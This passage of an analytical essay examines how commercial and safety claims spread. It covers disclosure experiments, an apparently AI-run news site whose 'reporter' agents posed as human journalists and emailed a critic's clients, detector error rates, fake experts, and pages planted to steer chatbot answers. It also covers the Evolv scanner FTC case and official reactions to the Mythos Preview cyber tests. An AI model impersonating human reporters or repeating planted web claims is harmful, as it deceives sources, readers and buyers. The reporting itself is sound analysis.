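| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But disclosure had led the advisers to inflate it by a further $4.00, so the estimates ended up higher, and the estimators earned less, than when the conflict was hidden. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

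The experiment was a game between strangers who would not meet again, whereas a reviewer with regular readers has a reputation to lose, and those readers can compare several reviews. Advisers in the experiment also had a conflict of interest whether or not they disclosed it. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them declined when they knew that the people they advised would be told about it. Those advisers could not hide a conflict once they had accepted it, but a sponsor can ask a reviewer to remove the disclosure label.

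## News coverage written by AI

Paid reviewers and influencers are people, so an audience can ask who they are and who pays them. But a publisher can now have a language model, the type of software behind chatbots, write articles without a byline and email people for quotes. The Wire by Acutus, the site with the AI "journalists", appears to have done both. It launched in December 2025 and does not name its owner.

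### How The Wire by Acutus made its articles

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the full title of the unwritten story and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who could find no such reporter and began investigating the site.

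In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) worked out how the site produced its articles by examining the code it sent to browsers and a data feed with the internal record of each article, both of which any visitor could open.

| Stage | What Johnston found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Topic form | Boxes for a topic, background information "for the AI to use" and suggested questions | Who filled in the form |
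| Interview | Fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent" that submits written answers | How many interviews took place |
| Draft | A "Generate Story Draft" button, a second button to try again, and a tool that extracts quotes from notes | How much anyone edited the result |
| Automated review | Scores for style, quotes and sources, with a list of problems and proposed corrections | Whether a person read the article first |
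| Publication | A median of ten seconds between the last correction and publication | Who pressed the button |

The site published 94 articles in less than four months. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written. The data feed independently supports this result, because some records stored the first version of a sentence under the label "aiOriginalText".

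The median time between resolving the first and last problems in an article was 44 seconds. Someone may have read the draft beforehand, so the article may have received more attention than that. But 42 of the 94 articles (45%) appeared while the software still marked them as needing revision.

Johnston called the reconstruction a best guess, since code can show what a system could do but not what it did each time. At least one interview seems to have taken place. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists" at the site. Many other quotes came from existing web pages. A few came from unnamed Republican Senate staff, and Johnston suspects that the site's operators supplied some of these.

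### The links to a PR firm and a super PAC

The code does not identify the site's owner. Johnston suspected Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm, because its president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site. That is a small sample, but the articles contained better evidence. One attacked the companies that manage drug benefits for US health insurers. Its internal source log listed statements by the drug makers' trade group PhRMA, a Novus client, although the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA. Another article quoted Hynes praising a governor's housing policy.

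The link to Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, was less direct. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded the super PAC. About 15% of the articles covered AI, and those articles tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments.

Each step makes such a conclusion less certain. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that Novus ran the site, 80% likely that Targeted Victory ordered the AI articles if Novus did run it, and 80% likely that Targeted Victory ordered them for Leading the Future if both of those are true. The probability that all three are true is then about 51% (0.8³).

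Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge. This is good evidence that someone working for the super PAC used the site, since it had little reason to invent an embarrassing contractor. It does not show that Novus owned the site or that the super PAC's leaders knew about it. Obsolete notes that OpenAI denies funding the super PAC.

The headlines overstated this evidence. Johnston's article said that the super PAC "may be using" the site, but its headline called it "OpenAI's super PAC" and said that it "appears to be funding" the site. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun", but the headline, *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, left out that caveat. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* went further, describing the site as "backed by massive companies" and almost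 all its articles as helpful to Novus's clients or their causes, whereas Johnston had written only that more than a third read like paid advocacy.

Model Republic, which published Johnston's article on April 24, belongs to the Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of OpenAI. Johnston also believed that the same political network had attacked him through an anonymous account on X. Both are reasons for caution about his inferences, but they matter less for the code, which others could inspect. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* relies on Johnston for its main findings, so it adds little independent evidence.

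Almost nobody read The Wire by Acutus, and Plagiarism Today reports that it published nothing new after the exposure. But for one article, the site emailed every listed client of a video company run by John Sherman, a broadcaster who warns about AI. It told them about remarks he had made on burning down data centres and asked whether they would keep working with him. Those emails could have lost Sherman clients even if nobody read the article.

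### How much of the news AI writes

Few publishers automate the whole process, but many use AI for part of it, and so do the companies that send them press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. It estimated that by the end of this period AI had written or substantially changed about 24% of the text on the distribution service Newswire and 16% on its larger rival PR Newswire. In releases about science and technology, the category closest to AI announcements, the share had reached almost 17% by late 2023.

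Pangram's later estimate for PR Newswire, 48% in June 2026, is not directly comparable with the one by Liang and colleagues. Pangram counts releases that contain any AI text, while Liang and colleagues estimated the share of all text that was written by AI. If half of releases contained AI text and AI had written a third of each of those, the first method would give 50% and the second 17%. Use of AI has probably grown since 2024, but these two figures cannot show by how much.

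In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 online articles that 1,528 newspapers published between June and September 2025.

| Articles | Share flagged as fully or partly AI-written |
|---|---|
| All articles | 9.1% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
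| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| News in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The science and technology row would include much of the news about AI, but the researchers did not report AI stories separately. The last row matters for policy debates because companies and politicians often make their case in opinion articles. Political figures, executives and scientists were the heaviest users of AI, while experienced columnists hardly used it. In the three national papers, the share of opinion articles on science and technology that were flagged rose from about 1% to 9%.

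Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI to write articles. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. AI may not explain the whole difference, because papers that rely on it may also have fewer editors.

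These counts miss AI-written text that reporters receive from sources. One article in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a Californian paper, passed as human-written but included a quote that AI had apparently written before the reporter received it. A chief executive's statement in a press release could enter the news in the same way.

Counts of whole websites are harder to interpret. According to Plagiarism Today, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI content sites in 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. The total includes sites on every subject, and a site without readers counts the same as a popular one. Some of the increase may also be due to NewsGuard searching more.

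### How detector errors affect the counts

An AI-text detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). People often judge detectors and their makers by the false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged.

Pangram says it wrongly flags one human-written news article in 100,000 (0.001%) as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues checked this against opinion articles published before December 2022, when very little published text can have come from a chatbot because ChatGPT had only appeared that November. Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 articles, or about 0.1%, which is a hundred times the company's figure but still low. Liang and colleagues used their own statistical method, which attributed 2% to 3% of press-release text to AI before ChatGPT existed.

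How much harm a given rate does depends on how common AI text is.

| Group | Share flagged | False-positive rate | Flags that could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on Newswire, 2024 | 23.8% | 2% to 3% | 7% to 10% |
| All US newspaper articles, 2025 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| News in three national papers, 2025 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Opinion in the same papers, late 2022 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Nearly all |

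The same detector can therefore give a reliable total for local newspapers and a doubtful one for a group that hardly uses AI. False positives are not a serious worry for The Wire by Acutus, where Pangram flagged 91 of 94 articles. Even at a false positive rate of 2%, it would have flagged only about two if humans had written them all.

False negatives are harder to measure, because researchers rarely know which published articles AI wrote. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels and 78.4% of its AI labels. If GPTZero was right whenever the two disagreed, and these rates held for the whole collection, the share of articles with AI text would be 0.784 × 9.1 + 0.016 × 90.9, or about 8.6%. That is close to Pangram's 9.1% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But more than a fifth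 of the flagged articles would be wrongly flagged, so it would be unfair to accuse any one writer on this evidence.

The detectors may also make the same errors. Liang and colleagues found that AI use levelled off after 2023, but warned that newer models may have become harder to detect. Pangram's software produced several of the figures in this area, including those for The Wire by Acutus, US newspapers and PR Newswire, so one fault in it could affect them all. Pangram Labs sells AI detection and is listed among the affiliations on the newspaper study's title page, so the check on old opinion articles deserves more weight than the company's own error rate.

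A detector can correctly flag AI use without showing what the AI did. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes a Harvard economist's *Financial Times* column about tariffs that Pangram rated 79% AI. The newspaper confirmed that he had used AI to condense a longer draft. This broke its rules, but the argument could still have been entirely his.

### Experts who may not exist

A quote from an independent expert usually suggests to readers that a reporter has checked a claim with someone, so an invented expert reassures them even though no such check took place.

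Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, examined 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. Their updated count, just under 10%, is 24 experts who did not exist, whom they could not verify online, or whom the article never named. This figure does not represent British news as a whole, because Waugh and Ponsford, who write for the trade publication Press Gazette, chose newspapers that had published fake experts before and searched for phrases such as "expert warns". An expert they could not trace may be real. They removed one person from their list after her employer, a dating website, defended her experience and said that it had not supplied a suspicious photograph.

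Nearly all the questionable articles began with PR companies that wanted links from news sites, which can raise their clients in search results. *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* (Waugh, 2025) describes three connected agencies that sent British reporters hundreds of emails. These included advice from a chef and a former police officer who were extremely hard to trace. Outlets including the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *New York Post* used the agencies' material. One of the agencies had earlier denied inventing people for another campaign.

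These articles were mostly about homes, travel and health. In a case closer to AI policy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, found AI-generated news stories quoting several invented EFF staff members. Invented staff may be harder to catch than an unknown chef, because the organisation is real and readers have no reason to look up each employee.

Better-known outlets have made similar mistakes. *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by an AI-generated "freelancer", according to the OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025). Tobitt's list of cases includes a *New York Times* article in which an AI tool had turned a summary of a Canadian politician's views into a quotation, and a supposed art therapist whom outlets such as *Forbes* and *Tom's Guide* quoted more than 30 times. An outlet's well-known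 name is therefore not enough to rule out such mistakes, although a list of scandals cannot show how often they happen.

### What chatbots leave out of summaries

Some people ask a chatbot to summarise an article instead of reading it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether such summaries claim more than the originals. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and checked them for three kinds of change. The study did not cover AI products, but a chatbot could easily make the same changes to a safety claim about the invented email assistant.

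| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A measured result becomes a general rule | 97% of the test messages failed | Malicious messages fail |
| The past becomes the present | The new version resisted more attacks | The new version resists more attacks |
| A result becomes advice | The version with the filter did better | Companies should use the filter |

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for a simple summary of each, 65 of the summaries did. When they told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. The researchers report these increases of 45 and 60 percentage points as the model's rate of overgeneralisation. Across three of the models, the rate ranged from 26% to 73%. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

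Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbots with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but if half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 83% of the chatbots' would have, which is less than twice the experts' share.

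Some of these changes are harmless. Doctors write in the present tense about treatments that work, and a broader statement may be true. Losing a phrase like "in these tests" is more serious when the subject is a security test, because the phrase may be the only sign that the result depends on particular attacks and settings.

The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and they tended to do worse than older ones. Later evidence is encouraging but addresses a different question. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers about cancer research papers. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. More importantly, a summary can be correct in every statement and still mislead by omission, and the larger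 models left out more than the smaller ones.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one reason for the overgeneralising. Models may treat sweeping scientific statements as more credible than they should, perhaps because developers train them to trust scientific sources. The paper also warns that chatbots may not account for unpublished studies that found no effect. A chatbot asked about an AI product's safety would have the same problem with tests that the company chose not to release.

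### Pages written for chatbots to find

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and marketers now write pages for them to find, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It need not involve lying. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, had models explain which pages they preferred and then rewrote other pages to match those preferences. The rewritten pages became more visible in the answers.

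AI tools can also repeat claims from a page that is entirely false. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain (2026) describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. Google told him that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free". That figure covers search in general, so it is weak evidence about a question that only one dishonest page has answered.

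Nobody else had written about hot dogs and technology journalists, so the chatbots had nothing to compare with his page. They would have more sources to compare with a false claim about a famous product. A new AI product may be closer to the hot dog case, since the company's own material could be most of what exists about it in its first week.

Some of this material makes claims about safety. Gizmodo mentions a cannabis gummy brand that got AI tools to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". In China, marketers make similar claims on a much larger scale. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a marketing service to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then traced a wider network from the accounts that carried them. They analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they judged to be paid promotion. Close variants of one title about which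 liver-support tablets were "best and safest" appeared 448 times on 176 accounts.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the shopping questions these articles were meant to answer. Of the 1,580 cited pages that they could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts in the network. The share was 20% when they counted every page that named one of the network's clients, but this includes genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share of pages directly from these accounts, at 18%. The researchers found none among the pages ChatGPT cited.

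In a second set of questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading rival brand 68% of the time. This doesn't show that the articles worked, because clients that published more were not named more often and some had a reputation of their own. In the first set, an answer named the client 59% of the time when it cited a page naming the client, and 15% otherwise, but a well-known brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers even if the articles had no effect. The researchers also didn't test whether the answers led anyone to buy an unsafe product. The clients sold mostly consumer goods, health products, finance and education, so the percentages may not apply to questions about AI safety.

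The study suggests that a small human audience is poor evidence that a site has no influence. The network's accounts on Bilibili, one of the three Chinese platforms in the study, had a median of nine followers. The Wire by Acutus also had few readers, but its operators had set it up to be read by the programs that collect pages for AI models. A file written for those models described the site as "independent journalism". Nobody has shown that a chatbot ever used its articles.

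Tang and colleagues advise the makers of AI assistants to treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence, so that a hundred copies of an advertisement don't count as a hundred opinions. They also found that promotion does not always hide bad news. One of the network's clients, a stock-tipping service, had received a regulatory penalty. When the researchers asked whether the service was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty, although the network had published articles defending its clients. A chatbot can report such a finding only if a regulator or an outside tester has published one.

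## How buyers and policymakers act on the claims

A claim can reach people without changing their beliefs or their actions, and even people who change their beliefs may not act on them. It is fairly easy to document that people saw a claim, but much harder to document that it changed a decision. Even the experiment on how doctors respond to funding disclosures measured only how willing they said they were to prescribe fictitious drugs.

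Two cases, the sale of AI weapons scanners to American schools and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, are documented well enough to follow claims through to decisions. Such cases show what people did after hearing a claim, and sometimes the reasons they gave, but they cannot show what people would have done if they had not heard it.

### The promise to detect all weapons

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. The scanner senses metal objects with low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and its software flags those that might be weapons. A guard's tablet then shows a box over the suspicious spot. Evolv sold the scanner as a replacement for metal detectors, one that people could walk through with their pockets full.

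In 2019 Evolv's homepage promised to "End the active shooter and terrorist threat", according to *How Evolv's Marketing Slogans Deceived The Public Across 5 Years* (2024) by IPVM, which tests security equipment and publishes its findings for subscribers. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, repeatedly claimed that the scanner could recognise "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives". At an investor conference in June 2022, George was asked whether it would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, where the gunman started firing before he entered the building. He said that the scanner would find any weapon carried through it: "We won't miss it."

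Evolv also had a report to show buyers from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which had tested its scanner. In 2022, Evolv promoted the report as "fully independent". IPVM later obtained the records behind the report, which showed that Evolv had paid for it, chosen the scoring criteria and edited 14 drafts, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS is poised to spend $17 million on AI weapons detection* (2023).

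The unpublished version recorded that the scanner missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs, or 42%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%, but even a quarter would contradict George's claim. Some pistols got through about one time in twelve. The public version left out these failures. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the testers' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers".

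Evolv replied that it had removed information because criminals could exploit any gap they read about, and that it explained the scanner's limits to customers in private. The security risk is a fair reason for not publishing which knives the scanner misses, but it does not justify telling the public that it misses none. AI companies give much the same reason for redacting their evaluators' reports.

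### What two school districts relied on

In March 2022, the school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv's scanning system for 13 schools. That October, a police officer walked through a scanner twice with a service revolver without setting off an alarm. Evolv told the district to raise the sensitivity, and the scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On October 31, a student carried a large knife through the scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times.

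The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* quotes the superintendent, Brian Nolan, as saying the district's investigation found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The district spent another $250,000 on replacement equipment for the high school. Staff later found three more knives in schools that still used Evolv, each time because somebody had reported the student.

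New York State covered most of Utica's original bill. The state reimburses such purchases according to a district's poverty level, and Nolan told The Intercept that Utica got back 93 cents on the dollar. That left the district paying about $260,000 of a $3.7 million purchase, which probably gave it less reason to question the seller's claims.

In April 2023, school district staff in Louisville, Kentucky, proposed spending $17 million over five years on Evolv scanners. They told the school board that schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, had found 30 guns in the year before they installed the scanners and three in the year after. The comparison persuaded Linda Duncan, a board member. "I think that's a pretty impressive reduction," she said, before giving the purchase her tentative approval.

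A fall in the number of guns found is ambiguous evidence for a gun detector, because students may have brought fewer guns or the scanners may have missed more of them. A spokesman for the Charlotte schools told Louisville Public Media that the scanners had found only one of the three guns. Staff had discovered the other two before anyone tried to bring them inside. Thirty may also have been unusually high, in which case some fall was likely anyway.

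The board heard all this from its own staff. Emails that Louisville Public Media (2023) reported in October show that a vendor's representative helped the staff prepare their presentation, was unhappy with the public's reaction, and asked the staff to help sway opinion. Duncan's case includes exposure, a stated belief and a decision, but she might have voted the same way without the figure, since she also said that all she had ever asked was for the district to "do something".

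Contrary evidence had less effect. Five days before the board's vote in May, Louisville Public Media covered Utica's experience and IPVM's findings about the edited report. Louisville went ahead with the scanners and had them in every high school by late 2024.

Anil Chitkara, one of Evolv's founders, told the same reporter that the company's "best proof point" was the 176,000 weapons its scanners had detected in 2022, among 350 million people. No one can tell from that count how many weapons the scanners missed. It is also hard to reconcile with Evolv's other figures. A spokesperson had put the 2022 total at 100,000 weapons, and George told investors that the scanners stopped 400 guns a day, or 146,000 a year. The company may have been counting different things over different periods, but a school board had no way to tell.

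### A British endorsement and a New York trial

In a press release on February 20, 2024, Evolv said that several testers, including the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), had judged its scanner "highly effective" at finding guns and a wide range of other weapons. The BBC found that the NPSA does not do this type of testing.

Evolv changed the release to say that an independent British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner using the NPSA's standards. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Metrix NDT objected to this too. The company said it had run tests, but it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit. A laboratory can measure how often a scanner detects a particular gun without deciding whether that is often enough for a school. Evolv had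 presented test results as a judgement that the scanner was good enough, and the use of a government standard as a government endorsement. Evolv now lists Metrix NDT's work as testing that Evolv commissioned.

That July, New York City began a month-long trial of the scanners at 20 subway stations. When the results came out, CBS News recalled that Mayor Eric Adams had called the technology "a game-changer for the transportation system across the globe". Police performed 2,749 scans, about 92 a day, and recovered 12 knives and no guns. The scanners also gave 118 false alarms. If they flagged all 12 knives, about one alarm in eleven was real.

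ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns in one-month* describes the four-sentence police statement, which did not mention how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused. The absence of guns is poor evidence of whether the scanners work, because nobody knows whether any rider in the trial was carrying one, though critics treated it as proof of failure. Sending officers through with test weapons would have been more informative.

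A buyer can learn more from the false alarms, especially by comparing them with those from other places. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* gives seven months of figures from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, where the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans. Staff confirmed 123 of these threats as weapons, so there were about 270 false alarms for each weapon. After the subway trial, IPVM and S.T.O.P., a New York privacy group that campaigns against such surveillance, watched visitors enter six venues.

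| Where | Share of harmless people or scans flagged |
|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 | 4% |
| Dorchester County schools | 23% |
| Six New York venues | 25%, and up to 54% on a rainy day |
| Utica, after officials raised the sensitivity | 50% |

Much of this variation probably comes from what people were carrying and how the operators had set the scanner. Students bring laptops and ring binders, which can set off false alarms. Raising the scanner's sensitivity catches more knives but also flags more binders. At a 50% false alarm rate, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv could therefore truthfully claim that its scanner detected many weapons, or that it ignored many harmless objects, but doing both at once was much harder.

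### The order and the customers who stayed

On November 26, 2024, the FTC filed a complaint in federal court alleging that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A second charge concerned the "fully independent" report. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv had allegedly helped design the test and sponsored luncheons at the testers' conferences. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business.

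A judge approved the agreed order on December 5. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing without reliable evidence. The order lists the ability to detect weapons, to ignore harmless items, and to do both together as separate claims, so each needs its own evidence. Evolv can still make any of these claims if it has that evidence, but EFF, the digital rights group, wrongly told its readers that the settlement stops the company from making them at all, and asked what it had left to sell.

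The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but few qualified. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) limits the offer to schools that signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023. It excludes schools that ran a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after trying the first ones. The complaint mentions a stabbing in the Utica school district, which bought its scanners a few weeks too early to qualify, if the BBC has the purchase date right.

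Schools that cancelled would owe nothing further but would get no money back. Ferguson explained that a unanimous Supreme Court ruling had stopped the FTC from using this kind of lawsuit to recover past payments. He thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. Another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the complaint but opposed that part of the order.

Evolv (2025) announced the result the following March, with a headline that 92% of eligible customers "Elect to Stay". Of 65 customers, 60 had kept their contracts and five had cancelled, giving up 24 scanners in total. But the notice Evolv had to send them read, "If you want to keep your contract, you don't have to do anything." The 60 therefore include any school that never answered. All five that left asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year, which suggests that removing a security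 system mid-year is awkward.

Many customers seemed to like the product. Cera and Koppelman interviewed school security directors who valued being shown where on the body an object was. One in California had asked police to walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the results. A director in Niagara Falls said that Evolv had been "nothing but forthright" about the scanner's limits. An investment fund affiliated with their publisher owned Evolv shares and stood to gain from a favourable article, as Cera and Koppelman disclosed at the top. They did not establish which of the districts they quoted had been allowed to cancel.

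Buyers who test a product themselves get better evidence than any advertisement provides. Their other reasons for keeping Evolv's scanner are weaker evidence of how well it works. Niagara Falls credited it with preventing major incidents, but most schools go years without one. Jason Russell, a school safety consultant who has recommended Evolv, admitted that "it's hard to prove what you prevent". Ken Trump, a consultant who advises against it, thought that school boards were "solving a political problem" more than a safety problem. In Dorchester County, one email about the false alarms read, "Doing nothing was NOT an option." A visible scanner reassures parents even if it misses knives, and removing it could alarm them.

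Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. GovTech's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* quotes the company as saying that the inquiry was about "historical marketing materials" and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The settlement made no finding about how well the scanner works. But the complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, so Evolv's summary leaves out an important part of the dispute.

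The correction does not seem to have hurt sales much. Baltimore's schools signed a $5.46 million contract while the FTC was investigating, and by March 2026 Evolv had more than 1,000 customers. Investors have done better than schools, and Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports a proposed payment to shareholders who said the company had misled them about the scanner, its testing and its accounts.

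### Official reactions to Mythos Preview

Officials reacted to Anthropic's danger claims much faster than they had to Evolv's safety claims. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to discuss it. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had talked to US officials before the launch, so officials may have known more than the public.

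| Date in 2026 | Official response | Published outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | None |
| April 10 | Bank of Canada meets major banks | None |
| April 14 and 15 | Bank of England governor warns of major risks; UK ministers write to business leaders | First test by the UK's AI Security Institute, published that week |
| April 22 | Group convened by the Bank of England calls the financial sector "prepared" | The same test |
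| May 15 | Joint warning from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority | A second test by the institute, two days old |
| May 29 | UK regulators are still not seeking new AI rules for finance | The same tests |

The first meetings therefore took place before any outsider had published a test. Bloomberg also pointed out that none of Anthropic's examples involved a financial institution. The closest was a serious browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as a bank's. That falls short of a threat to the banking system.

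Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had said in its announcement that wider sales depended on safeguards it was developing. Viewers could have thought that the government was in charge of the release.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on April 14 that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world" open. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that he wanted regulators to assess the implications of Anthropic's new model quickly.

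The best evidence that the announcement changed officials' priorities comes from the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview dominated the discussions, although just over a week earlier most policymakers had expected to spend the meetings on the conflict in the Middle East. The announcement explains this change better than anything else in the record of those ten days, but its effects can't be separated from those of the news coverage, which arrived at the same time.

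### One test in several wordings

The AI Security Institute's tests gave British officials evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. The institute called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

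Other organisations then described the result in their own words. On April 16, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, said that models such as Mythos had "substantially more" offensive ability than any the institute had tested. About a week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, then called this "a clear escalation" in the next sentence. Either adverb is defensible, because 22 steps is 38% more than 16 but still ten short of the full attack. A security manager who read only techUK's summary would have formed a rather different impression of the test from one who read only Ofcom's message.

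The ministers' letter was more general. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that new AI models "are becoming capable" of work that used to require rare expertise. This claim fits the institute's results and does not depend on Anthropic's figures.

In a joint statement on May 15, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury went further, writing that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. Two days earlier, the institute had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated attacks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These results support the claim about speed, but the institute had only estimated how long a person would need, and its simulated networks had no active defenders.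 The regulators may also have seen confidential evidence, since Anthropic had by then agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of global regulators that Bailey chairs, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). A bank reading the statement could not tell how much of it came from tests and how much from the company.

Official reassurance deserves the same scrutiny. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group, convened by the Bank of England, concluded that banks were prepared at a single meeting on April 22. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reports that more than five weeks later, British banks still had no access to the model to check their own systems. Some Wall Street banks had been testing it since mid-April. The group may have meant that its members had sound plans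 for any serious attack, but they could hardly have known how their software would hold up against Mythos.

### When weak evidence is enough

It can be reasonable for officials to act on an unchecked claim. How much evidence they need depends on how expensive or disruptive the response would be and what harm it could prevent.

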